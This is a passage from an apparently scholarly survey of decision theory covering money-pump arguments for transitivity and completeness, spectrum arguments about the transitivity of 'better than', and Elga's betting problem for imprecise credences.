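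## Transitivity, money pumps and spectrum arguments

The complete class theorem starts from agents that already have utilities, but no assignment of utilities fits preferences that form a cycle. The money pump is the best-known argument that such preferences are irrational. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference one lump of sugar makes and prefers less sugar when she can't taste a difference. She therefore prefers one lump (A) to two (B), and two lumps to three (C). But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A.

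### Three swaps for a cup of coffee

Suppose she has A, and a waiter will offer her up to three swaps: C for A, then B for C, then A for B at a charge of 1 cent. He makes each offer only if she accepted the one before. Let A− be a one-lump coffee that costs her 1 cent. If she strictly prefers A to B, there should be some charge small enough that she also prefers A− to B, and we can suppose that 1 cent is small enough. She prefers what she is offered every time, so she accepts all three swaps and ends up with A−, although she could have kept A for free. (Mr. S. paid for every switch, but one payment is enough.)

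This is myopic choice, in which an agent treats each decision as if it were the last. Considering whole plans doesn't necessarily help. The drinker can't aim for the best outcome, because for each of A, B and C, she prefers one of the others. Gustafsson considers a more permissive rule, on which an option is acceptable unless she prefers some other option both to it and to everything she prefers it to. The rule excludes A− but allows A, B and C, so she might plan to accept two swaps and end up with B. But by the time the waiter offers A− for B, she can no longer keep A for free. She prefers A− to B, so she abandons her plan and pays.

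Her mistake is to ignore how she will respond to later offers. A money-pump argument assumes that she knows the offers in advance, so she can use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice and working back to the first:

- At the third offer, she would accept, because she prefers A− to B.
- At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to A−, while refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C to A, and so presumably to A−, so she would refuse.
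- At the first offer, accepting would therefore lead to C, while refusing would leave her with A. She accepts.

She makes one swap, stops with C and pays nothing.

### Paying before the swaps begin

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) reverses the order of the offers. In its Upfront Money Pump, the drinker again starts with A, but the series ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

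| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she expects to end up with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | B | accept |
| 2 | B | C | accept |
| 3 | C | A | accept |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At the third offer she would take C. At the second, she would take B to avoid ending up with C. At the first, she pays 1 cent to keep A, because otherwise she would end up with B. So looking ahead leads her to pay for something she could have kept for free.

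In 2000, Rabinowicz had already designed a pump for agents with foresight. It uses the three swaps of the standard pump, but always runs for three rounds, and the waiter repeats any offer the drinker refuses. Backward induction leads her to accept all three swaps and end up with A−. However, this reasoning assumes that even after an irrational choice she would go on choosing rationally and trusting herself to do so, although one mistake may give her good reason to expect another.

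The Upfront pump doesn't need this assumption. It works as long as she stays rational, and trusts herself, at points she can reach by rational choices. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. She would then still trust herself at the second. If it were rational to refuse that too, she would take C at the third. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and she would take B. She can work this out at the first offer, and she prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer can't be rational either.

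The same proof fails for the older pump, because accepting a swap there doesn't end the series. If we suppose that it is rational to refuse the first swap, accepting it may be a mistake, and we can't assume that the agent would choose well afterwards. She might end up with C instead of A−. Refusing would lead to B, which she prefers to C, so the supposition leads to no contradiction. In the Upfront pump, accepting a swap ends the series, so there are no later choices to predict.

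The charge can also be much larger. Suppose that, however much she has to pay, she prefers each option to the next one in the cycle as long as it costs only 1 cent more. The waiter can then add offers at the beginning of the series, each 1 cent dearer than the one after it, until the opening offer is to keep A for just over $1 million. By the same reasoning, she accepts. (Few people's preferences are that stable, since someone about to lose her savings would presumably stop caring about a lump of sugar.)

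Tom Dougherty avoids backward induction by giving the agent one unit each of A, B and C. Each of the three swaps, such as an A for a C, is then an improvement whatever other swaps she makes, but together they return her to where she started, minus the charge. This works only if the goods come in units and her preferences don't depend on what she already has. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that one swap might affect how rationally she responds to the next.

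Gustafsson accepts that paying 1 cent in the Upfront pump is sensible, given that the drinker would otherwise end up with B, but says that she can't get A for free because her preferences are cyclic. To conclude that the preferences are irrational, he needs two further premises. One is that a rational agent doesn't knowingly pay for what it could have kept for free. The other is that if preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they meet. Anyone who shares Hájek's doubts about avoiding Venice is likely to reject the second premise, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether being exploitable shows that an agent is irrational. The drinker might also escape the argument by resolute choice, or by counting "A for 1 cent when I could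 have had it free" as a different outcome from A−.

### Indifference that isn't transitive

Transitivity rules out more than cycles of strict preference. Suppose the drinker now cares only about taste and money, not sugar. She is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but still prefers C to A. These preferences violate transitivity, but the Upfront pump doesn't work against them because it requires a strict preference at every step.

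Gustafsson's first method creates a cycle by adding small charges. The agent prefers C to A, so she should also prefer C−, which is C with a small charge, to A. Since she is indifferent between B and C, she should prefer B to C−, and so should also prefer B− to C− if the charge on B is small enough. Since she is indifferent between A and B, she should prefer A to B−. She then has cyclic preferences, preferring A to B−, B− to C−, and C− to A.

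The added premise is that if she is indifferent between two options, charging for one makes her prefer the other. This premise is a case of transitivity, so someone who doubts transitivity needn't accept it. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the trip to Boston costs $1. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and he has a separate money pump for such gaps. The argument for transitivity therefore depends on his more controversial argument for completeness.

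His second method uses gambles. Suppose a roulette wheel can stop on red, blue or green, and each gamble delivers one of the coffees:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

G1 is as good as G2 for her on red and blue, and better on green, where it gives her C instead of A. In the same way, G2 is better than G3 on blue, and G3 is better than G1 on red. So she prefers G1 to G2, G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, and the waiter can use the Upfront pump on the gambles. The added premise is a dominance principle: if an agent weakly prefers one gamble's outcome to another's in every event, and strictly prefers it in some event with positive probability, she prefers the first gamble overall. This principle doesn't assume transitivity, though Gustafsson grants that it may assume part of the independence axiom.

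One of the two objections in Mongin (2012), *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, is that the probabilities have to be the agent's own. If she is certain that the wheel won't stop on red, G3 is no longer better than G1, and the cycle disappears. But her preferences still violate transitivity, because she would prefer G1 to G2 and G2 to G3 while being indifferent between G1 and G3, so Mongin isn't quite right to describe them as a well-behaved ordering. The exploiter also only has to find three events that she does consider possible.

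Mongin's other objection is that preferences may depend on events. A rock climber is choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061). If he is very fit next year, he will find them all equally dull, and if he is unfit, he will find them equally horrendous. He will care about height only if he is moderately fit, and then only about large differences, so he will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of the others. Gambles on his fitness produce no cycle, because a cycle requires at least three strict preferences and he has a strict preference in only one of the three events.

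One could use the roulette wheel instead. Mongin replies that each colour leaves the climber's fitness open, so it doesn't determine a definite preference. But we can apply the dominance principle to the nine combinations of colour and fitness. If the climber considers them all possible and doesn't care about colours, each gamble in the cycle is better than the next in exactly one combination and no worse in the others, so the cycle returns. Mongin's objection is more effective when the agent is superstitious about colours, as in another of his examples. But to escape every version of the argument, such an agent would have to be superstitious about every randomizing device, so the objection limits the argument's scope less than it first appears.

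### From torture to mosquito bites

All of this concerns preferences, but the most influential case against transitivity concerns which things are better than others. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) reports asking thousands of people two questions. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. The second is whether, in a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month, it would be better to have two years of excruciating torture, with no lasting damage and no memory of it afterwards, or a sixteenth bite every month. He estimates that over 95 per cent choose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second.

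These answers are the basis of the spectrum argument, which Stuart Rachels first used against transitivity in 1993. It has four premises that can't all be true:

- Trade-off: Any pain is better than one that is slightly less intense but lasts much longer.
- Steps: A finite series of slight reductions in intensity leads from torture to the discomfort of a mosquito bite.
- Endpoints: The discomfort of a mosquito bite, however long it lasts, is better than two years of torture.
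- Transitivity: Anything that is better than Y is also better than everything that is worse than Y.

Trade-off implies that two years of torture is better than a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer, which is better than a still milder and longer one, and so on through the series. Transitivity then implies that the torture is better than the very long mosquito bite at the end of the series, which contradicts Endpoints.

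The series must be finite. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve called an earlier statement of the argument invalid, as Carlson discusses in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*. If each reduction in intensity can be smaller than the last, the series may never reach a mild pain, much as Achilles never seems to catch the tortoise.

Temkin once concluded that "better than" isn't transitive. He now claims only that at least one premise must be false, and can't bring himself to reject any of them. But he explains how Transitivity could fail. If each outcome had a degree of goodness that depended only on its own features, "better than" would be transitive because "greater than" is. He suggests that the relevant considerations may instead depend on which outcomes are being compared. For example, we more or less multiply intensity by duration when comparing two pains of similar intensity, but not when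 one pain would ruin part of a life and the other would hardly affect it.

### Denying a step or accepting the conclusion

Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, considers Trade-off the least plausible premise because it combines so many judgments, whereas Endpoints requires only one comparison, between two very different experiences. If the steps were independent and we were 95 per cent confident of each of 25, we would be only 28 per cent confident of them all. But they aren't independent, since the same reasoning supports each one, and anyone who denies a step has to explain why a slight relief from pain is worth so much at that step.

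Others keep Trade-off and accept that enough mosquito bites would be worse than torture. Total utilitarians take this view and add that our intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable. Temkin replies that they must also accept that giving enough people one lick of a lollipop each would outweigh an innocent person's years of agony and lonely death.

Handfield tries to avoid huge numbers. His series has only twelve pains, including food poisoning, flu, migraine and a bee sting, and it goes from a month of torture to some years of a mosquito bite. This makes the utilitarian's conclusion harder to accept, but it also makes the steps larger and easier to deny. Smaller steps lead to longer durations, as in Nebel's (2017) *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, where the duration doubles at each step in a series of 26 pains and the last one goes on for 2²⁵ years, or about 34 million.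 It is therefore hard to make every step compelling while keeping the final pain short enough to imagine.

Nebel also objects that the reasoning, when applied to combinations of good and bad experiences, implies that something good can be worse than something that isn't good. Most people who are willing to give up Transitivity would find this implication much harder to accept.

### Gaps, thresholds and almost better

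Someone can deny that the shorter pain is better at some step without holding that the longer one is better. Handfield imagines a man who can't decide between years of flu and a longer period of migraine. He won't swap either for the other, even for a small bonus. If neither is better and they aren't equally good, the chain of betterness breaks at that step.

One such gap isn't enough. Suppose it comes between flu and migraine, and every other step holds. Then migraine is better than all the later pains, including the mosquito bite. The mosquito bite is better than torture, and torture is better than all the other pains up to and including flu. By Transitivity, migraine is better than flu, so there is no gap between them. This no longer follows if there is a second gap elsewhere in the series.

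Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, accept that gaps can block the argument, but find a significant drawback. If torture is worse than a mosquito bite of any duration, the gaps must be what they call radical. Suppose instead that at every step, the milder pain would become worse than its predecessor if it lasted long enough. Chaining these durations together would give a mosquito bite long enough to be worse than torture. So at some step, the slightly milder pain never becomes worse than its predecessor, however long it lasts. Handfield's own series avoids this drawback because its durations are fixed.

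Handfield and Rabinowicz think that appeals to vagueness have a similar drawback. If "awful" is vague, there may be a point where pain stops being awful, but no fact about exactly where it is, just as no exact height separates tall people from the rest. Temkin and Rachels object that the spectrum argument isn't a sorites argument. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, answers with an example that is both a spectrum argument and a sorites argument. Say that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity. A slightly weaker pleasure can always outdo a stronger one by lasting longer only if a slight loss of intensity never turns an ecstatic pleasure into one that isn't, which is the faulty premise of a sorites argument. "Outdoes" is clearly transitive, so vagueness must be the right diagnosis in this example.

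The example also makes the drawback look more tolerable. A pleasure that isn't ecstatic can't outdo one that is, however long it lasts, and nobody finds this paradoxical. But the example relies on a threshold, and Thomas leaves open whether vagueness is the best diagnosis of every spectrum argument. Someone who sees no important difference between awful pain and pain just short of awful won't be persuaded that "better than" works the same way.

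Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) explain why every step seems convincing. They argue that in some steps one option is only "almost better" than the other, a relation that isn't transitive and can form cycles, as majority preferences can. For example, suppose there are 25 reasonable ways to weigh intensity against duration. Each gives a transitive ranking but treats a different step in Nebel's series as the decisive improvement. At every step, 24 of the 25 rankings favour the shorter pain, but all 25 rank the final mosquito bite as better than the torture.

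### Ignoring small differences

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, trace the intuitions to a mental shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect but not in another, people often ignore the similarity and decide by the other respect. Suppose an employer treats scores as similar if they differ by at most 1, and goes by intelligence when neither pair of scores is similar:

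| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer chooses X over Y and Y over Z on experience, but Z over X on intelligence. In the spectrum argument, neighbouring pains are similar in intensity but not in duration, so people decide by duration. Torture and a mosquito bite aren't similar in either respect, so intensity counts again.

Voorhoeve and Binmore apply this to Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who can turn a dial that gives her a permanent electric current. She receives $10,000 for each notch she turns it up, to a maximum of 1,000, but can never turn the dial back. Adjacent settings can't always feel the same, although Quinn supposed they do, because then the last setting would feel like no current at all. In a revised version, she notices slight increases but always thinks the money outweighs them. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest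 that she compare each setting directly with zero. She might need $60,000 to be as well off at zero as at notch 11, but be willing to pay up to $50,000 to stay at zero rather than move to notch 749. Ranking the settings by these amounts makes her preferences transitive.

This is useful for someone who already wants transitive preferences. The subjects in Amos Tversky's experiments usually thought they had made a mistake when they learned their choices formed a cycle. It is weaker as an argument for transitivity, because giving every setting a price guarantees a transitive ranking whether or not betterness is transitive. Temkin's view that different considerations matter in different comparisons also predicts the same judgments, so the shortcut explains them without showing which are false.

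### True by meaning?

John Broome holds that Transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", as it is of other comparatives such as "taller than". Temkin replies that people may use the words that way, but that he is asking what there is most reason to rank higher, taking everything relevant into account. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what goodness is like, which the meaning of a word can't settle.

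If Broome is right, one of the other premises must be false, but the meaning of "better" doesn't determine which. Even if he is wrong, it doesn't follow that we should give up Transitivity. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that we can accept much of Temkin's picture and keep the principle. For example, "better than" could be transitive even if a meal's value depends on what else was on the menu.

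### From preference to betterness

A money pump is relevant to betterness only if people should prefer what is better. Suppose someone accepts every premise of the spectrum argument except Transitivity, and always prefers the better option. She starts with Handfield's mosquito bite and pays a little to exchange it for the shorter bee sting. She keeps paying to move to the next pain up the series until she reaches torture, then pays to go back to the mosquito bite. Handfield concludes that betterness is transitive, because otherwise rationality might require her to pay to end up where she started.

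Temkin answers that the pump shows only that it is irrational to keep acting on such preferences. He adds that always choosing the better of the options at hand is a poor rule, since it gives smokers no reason to quit. The Upfront pump weakens this reply because it works on people who look ahead. Rachels answers more directly that a rational agent wouldn't go along with the trades, and that anyone who rejects Transitivity will also reject the assumption that rational agents always prefer what is better and act accordingly.

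Handfield objects that they then need another theory of choice. If she chooses from the whole series at once, no option is best, so she might as well pick at random, even if that means torture. But Gustafsson's rule for cyclic preferences seems to avoid this. The mosquito bite is better than the torture, and presumably also better than the few similar pains that the torture is better than, so the rule excludes torture. Horta likewise argues in *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* that there are several ways to decide which option in a spectrum is best overall, none of which depends on whether betterness is transitive. A series of offers is harder to deal with, since the same rule didn't protect the coffee drinker from the standard pump.

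A money pump can't show by itself that betterness is transitive, because a defender of intransitive betterness can deny that we should always prefer the better of two options. But this denial is hard to defend. Temkin explains "better" in terms of what there is most reason to rank as more desirable, and it would be strange if someone who knew all those reasons, and cared about nothing else, had to prefer something different. The difference between preference and betterness also limits Broome's argument. Even if "better than" is transitive by definition, people can have cyclic preferences among things they don't rank by how good they are, and the definition gives them no reason to change those preferences.

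## Incomplete preferences and imprecise credences

Gustafsson's case for transitivity partly depends on a separate argument for completeness, which is probably the most disputed of the axioms. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Aumann, Truman Bewley, Michael Mandler and Savage among those who deny that rationality requires completeness, although Savage's first postulate includes it. A similar question arises for beliefs, because someone may have no exact credence in a proposition, just as they may have no preference between two options.

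### Is it a gap or indifference?

Suppose again that the walker has no preference between carrying an umbrella and wearing a hot raincoat, even when the umbrella comes with a ten-pence charge. If she were indifferent between them, the charge would make her prefer the raincoat, so the usual conclusion is that she has a preferential gap. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument because it works equally well if we make one option slightly better.

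*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2024) adds a version where the change makes the option neither better nor worse. A music lover has no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and the first of two Bob Dylan concerts. She is indifferent between the two concerts, but prefers the second to the opera because of one bleak song. If she were also indifferent between the opera and the first concert, her indifference would not be transitive.

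Each version of the argument assumes some form of transitivity. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that the argument can't count against completeness unless we already have a reason to give up completeness rather than transitivity. Savage's choice of basic relation shows that either could be given up. He used "is not preferred to", which is complete by definition because two options can't each be preferred to the other. Under that definition, the walker's preferences are complete but not transitive.

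Van Hees and colleagues show that if we want to establish only that there is a gap somewhere among the three options, we can make the weaker assumption that no cycle of "at least as preferred" includes a strict preference. They also point out that a complete ranking of the three options could still be free of cycles of strict preference, in which case at least one option is at least as good as every other. So these examples need not prevent rational choice.

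Calling the walker's preference gap "indifference" doesn't protect her from exploitation, because Gustafsson's pump for gaps works on any lack of preference that remains when a small charge is added to one option. A more promising alternative is that she has a complete ranking, but it is indeterminate which one. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, but works if they must be complete but can be indeterminate.

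### Agreement among utility functions

We can model gaps with a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent finds X at least as preferred as Y when every function in the set gives X at least as much expected utility. Where the functions disagree, there is a gap. Two functions are enough for the walker:

| | Umbrella | Umbrella with a 10p charge | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| If staying cool matters more | 6 | 5.9 | 5 |
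| If free hands matter more | 5 | 4.9 | 6 |

Both functions rank the free umbrella above the one with the charge, but they differ on how each umbrella compares with the coat. If the walker were indifferent between the free umbrella and the coat, a single function would assign both the same number.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over lotteries have a description of this kind if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. Adding completeness reduces the set to a single function (apart from changes of scale). In von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, completeness guaranteed an exact probability at which a gamble became as good as a given outcome. Without completeness, there may be a range of probabilities at which the person prefers neither. Gustafsson cites Aumann's example of someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery between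 coffee and tea if coffee is likely, prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely, and has no preference for a range of probabilities in between.

The model can produce a preference between two gambles even when there is none between the outcomes they give in each case. Suppose one gamble gives the walker the umbrella if a coin lands heads and the coat if it lands tails, and a second gives her the coat and 10p on heads and the umbrella and 10p on tails. If 10p is worth 0.1, both utility functions give the first gamble an expected utility of 5.5 and the second 5.6. So she prefers the second, even though she knows that however the coin lands, she won't prefer what it gives her to what the first would have given her.

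Some philosophers conclude that the walker may rationally have no preference between the gambles. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, disagree. In their version, the options are careers in law and poetry, and one of the gambles adds a dollar to whichever career results. Both gambles offer the same chance of each career, so fulfilment gives no reason to prefer either, while money gives a reason to prefer the gamble with the extra dollar. This seems right, because the walker has a reason to prefer more money and no reason to care which side of the coin goes with which option.

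### A pump that permits a loss

The simplest money pump against gaps comes from Ruth Chang. Let A be the free umbrella, B the coat and A− the umbrella with a 10p charge. The walker starts with A. An exploiter offers her B for it and, if she accepts, offers her A− for B. She has no preference between the options in either trade, so neither trade goes against her preferences. But if she makes both, she has paid 10p for an umbrella she could have kept for free.

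However, her preferences do not require her to accept. She can keep the umbrella, or take the coat and stop there, and be no worse off by her own standards. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing. It is also an unreliable way to make money, because the exploiter may end up with an umbrella in place of a coat. The coffee drinker was in a worse position, because her cyclic preferences led her to pay at the first offer.

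Gustafsson thinks the walker should refuse the first trade. He derives this from four premises:

- Single sourings: It is irrational to turn down an option and then choose a soured version of it at the next step, if one knew in advance what the choices would be.
- Rational decomposition: If a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's preferences and credences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
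- Separability: Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that are still ahead.
- Future-choice independence: Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

Suppose the walker accepts both trades, and neither her preferences nor her credences are irrational. By the first two premises, at least one of her choices is irrational. It can't be the swap of B for A−, because A is no longer available by then and she has no preference between B and A−. So her mistake was to accept B. By future-choice independence, accepting B is a mistake even if she then keeps B. Under Gustafsson's more general rule, precautionary backward induction, an agent should avoid a choice that might rationally lead to something worse than the alternative but can't lead to anything she prefers to the alternative.

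This is surprising advice for someone who knows that she will keep the coat. The only danger is her own later choice, which nobody else controls. Gustafsson replies that the four premises don't mention her expectations, so they are no less plausible when she is certain of what she will do. If she answers that she has a tie-breaking rule and that departing from it would be irrational, she has rejected separability.

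Rabinowicz suggested a counterexample to rational decomposition. The walker might take the coat because one of her utility functions ranks it higher, then swap it for A− because the other ranks A− higher. Each step is reasonable on some way of weighing her concerns, even though A− is worse than A on every way of weighing them. Gustafsson answers that if none of her choices is irrational, the irrationality of the sequence never gives her a reason to stop. This is a fair objection to relying on the sequence's irrationality for guidance, but a sequence can be bad even if no rule would have prevented it.

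### The Precaution Money Pump

An agent who follows the precautionary rule avoids Chang's pump but is vulnerable to a longer one. Let A−− be the umbrella with a 20p charge and B− the coat with a 10p charge, and suppose that charges this small don't close the gap between umbrella and coat. The walker starts with A, and the series ends as soon as she accepts an offer:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she might end up with | Her choice |
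|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | accept |
| 2 | A−− | B | either |
| 3 | B | A or B− | accept |
| 4 | B− | A | either |

She reasons backward from the last offer, where she has no preference between A and B−, so she might choose either. At the third offer, refusing could leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get her anything she prefers to B, so the precautionary rule requires her to accept. At the second offer, she has no preference between A−− and B, so she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and she doesn't expect it to get her anything she prefers to A−. So she pays 10p for the umbrella, although she could have kept it for free by refusing all four offers.

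Besides the four premises behind the precautionary rule, the argument assumes that if a gap between two options remains after a small worsening of one, it also remains after some small worsening of the other. (Gustafsson stipulates that a gap remains after some worsening of at least one of them.) The series of offers must also be possible. The other premises, about backward induction, paying for what one could have kept for free, and situations the agent may never face, are the same as for the Upfront pump.

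Gustafsson published another argument of this type, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, in 2025. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. The extra assumptions are not trivial. A short-sighted walker would refuse to pay either 10p or 20p for an umbrella she already has. The walker in the argument pays because she looks ahead and follows the precautionary rule, which depends on separability and on the claim that a bad sequence must contain a bad choice.

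Completeness can also seem to demand too much, since nobody has an opinion about every pair of options. Gustafsson answers that a preference need only be a disposition to rank two options if one compares them, much as a calculator can work out sums it hasn't stored. This accounts for pairs that a person has never considered, but not for someone who carefully compares an umbrella and a coat and still has no preference.

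### Never choosing worse than what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that agents with gaps never choose an option strictly worse than one they have already turned down. If the walker has given up the umbrella for the coat, she won't accept the umbrella with a charge. This policy also blocks the Precaution pump. If she refuses B at the third offer, she can't accept B− at the fourth, so refusing is safe. If she refuses A− at the first offer, she can't accept A−− at the second. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B, both free, so she has no reason to pay.

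Thornley also argues that following the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and uses backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and the agent preferred B to C. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too. The agent would have foreseen this, so it would have chosen A and never faced the choice between B and C. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

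The policy does conflict with separability. Two walkers with the same preferences might both be choosing between a coat and an umbrella with a 10p charge. If only one of them had earlier turned down a free umbrella, only she must now keep the coat. Gustafsson regards the lost option as a sunk cost, which should no longer matter to her. Sunk costs usually lead people astray by making them do something they would otherwise disprefer, however, and here she has no preference either way. A tie-breaking rule that refers to the past does her no harm by her own standards and protects her from a sure loss. Gustafsson can still insist that rationality doesn't *require* her to follow such a rule, but he also needs to show that she can't rationally rely on it. (Resolute choice in general is more demanding, because it can require someone to carry out a plan against their present preferences.)

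Sami Petersen proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can't compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses any plan that is acceptable now, unless that plan was previously worse than another plan that is acceptable now. An agent that follows this rule is opportunistic if it satisfies the no-cycle condition that van Hees and colleagues used and knows how each choice will turn out.

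Under uncertainty, the result depends on how the agent plans. An agent that picks its favourite plan afresh at each step is still safe as long as the probabilities of events don't depend on what it plans to do after them. An agent that uses backward induction doesn't need this restriction, but the condition about earlier plans is essential. Petersen also shows that a similar form of backward induction without that condition can leave an agent with preference gaps worse off than necessary.

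### Does the policy complete the preferences?

Once the walker has turned down the umbrella for the coat, she will refuse the umbrella with a charge, just as she would if she preferred the coat. As she turns down more options, she may behave more like someone with complete preferences. If so, she could avoid losses only by giving up, in practice, the gaps in her preferences that she was trying to keep.

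Petersen replies that we should look at what was permissible at the start. A mule that can't compare hay with water may pick one arbitrarily and walk towards it. We can then predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers the one it picked, or that it couldn't have picked the other. One critic responds that this only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because the agent selects a plan then and afterwards behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan.

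Both descriptions seem accurate. Over many separate walks, the walker sometimes takes the umbrella and sometimes the coat, and a ten-pence charge announced in advance doesn't determine which she takes. An agent with a single utility function wouldn't do this. But on any one walk, her choices may look like those of someone with a preference. Which description matters depends on the purpose, and designers who want to build AI systems with gaps in their preferences have to consider what the system does after it has chosen a plan.

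Petersen also considers agents who face choices they didn't foresee. If the new choices involve only familiar options, the agent's choices among the acceptable ones remain arbitrary. If the options are new, earlier choices can settle later ones, but only to a limited extent. If the options divide into classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none from different classes, then at least as many options as there are classes remain open to arbitrary choice.

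The limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because most preference gaps don't divide options into separate classes. The walker can't compare the umbrella with the coat, but she would prefer either to a coat that costs her £50. Because she can compare the £50 coat with both, the umbrella and the free coat can't be in separate classes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover her, though it may cover an agent designed to have gaps that do divide its options this way.

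### Two bets on one proposition

An agent has imprecise credences if a set of probability functions best describes its opinion. It is more confident in one proposition than another if every function in the set gives the first a higher probability. For instance, someone asked whether it will rain next June in a town they have never heard of might have credences ranging from 0.2 to 0.8. Even if they value money in proportion to its amount, they can have gaps in their preferences between bets. Petersen uses a theorem by Richard Bradley that combines this model with sets of utilities. The theorem represents many agents with incomplete preferences by sets of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a desirability function.

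Adam Elga devised a test for agents with imprecise credences in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). A bookmaker offers the agent a bet on H, the proposition that it will rain, and immediately afterwards a bet against H. The agent knows about both offers in advance and learns nothing between them.

| | H true | H false | Expected value if P(H) = 0.2 | Expected value if P(H) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
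| Bet on H | +$15 | −$10 | −$5 | +$10 |
| Bet against H | −$10 | +$15 | +$10 | −$5 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Someone with a precise credence who values money in this way will never refuse both bets, because the bet on H is favourable if their credence is above 0.4 and the bet against H is favourable if it is below 0.6. But on a common view of imprecise credences, an agent may choose any option that at least one function in its set ranks highest. Refusing the bet on H ranks highest under the function that gives H a probability of 0.2, and refusing the bet against H ranks highest under the one that gives it 0.8. The agent may therefore refuse each bet, and if it refuses both, it forgoes the $5 it was certain to gain by accepting both.

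The bookmaker can turn this into a sure loss by taking the other side of the bets. With the first bet, the agent wins $10 if H is true and loses $15 if it is false. With the second, it wins $10 if H is false and loses $15 if it is true. The first bet is favourable at a credence of 0.8 in H and the second at 0.2, so the agent may accept each in turn. If it accepts both, it loses $5 whether or not H is true. As in Chang's pump, the agent's attitudes permit these choices but don't require them.

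### Planning ahead, looking back, or accepting the loss

The agent can try to avoid this by planning ahead. Suppose it applies Gustafsson's precautionary rule to Elga's original bets. If it refuses the bet on H, it may end up with nothing or with the bet against H. If it accepts, it may end up with the bet on H or with a certain $5. The $5 is better than nothing, and no result of accepting is worse than any result of refusing. So the agent should accept the first bet, after which it can no longer end up with nothing. By the same reasoning, it should refuse the first of the reversed bets.

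Foresight with the precautionary rule solves Elga's problem, but it exposes the agent to the Precaution pump, which does force a loss. Let A be no bet and B the original bet on H, whose expected value ranges from −$5 to $10. Even after a charge of $1 or $2 is subtracted from A, the agent prefers neither A nor B to the other, so it will pay $1 at the first offer just to be left without a bet.

The agent could instead let past choices constrain later ones. If it refuses the bet on H, it must then take the bet against H, because refusing both would leave it with nothing when it could have had a certain $5. This rule protects it from both of Elga's series and from the Precaution pump. But after refusing the first bet, it bets exactly like someone with a credence in H below 0.4, though it has learned nothing about the weather. Elga objects that an earlier offer should make no difference to whether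 the agent may refuse the later one. A defender can reply, as with the umbrella, that the earlier offer only breaks a tie. The agent doesn't treat the offer as evidence about rain, so its credences can remain as imprecise as before.

A third reply is that both refusals are permissible and the sequence is just unfortunate. Elga, like Gustafsson, thinks that an irrational sequence must include something irrational at a particular time. The agent differs from Pettigrew and Briggs's cinema-goer, who sells tickets at a loss after a change of mind, because its credences stay the same throughout. It also knows about both bets from the start and sees that taking both would be better than taking neither. The reply is more convincing for an agent that can't foresee the second offer. For one that can, looking back seems the best of the three replies, because it prevents the loss without requiring a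 precise credence or a choice the agent disprefers.

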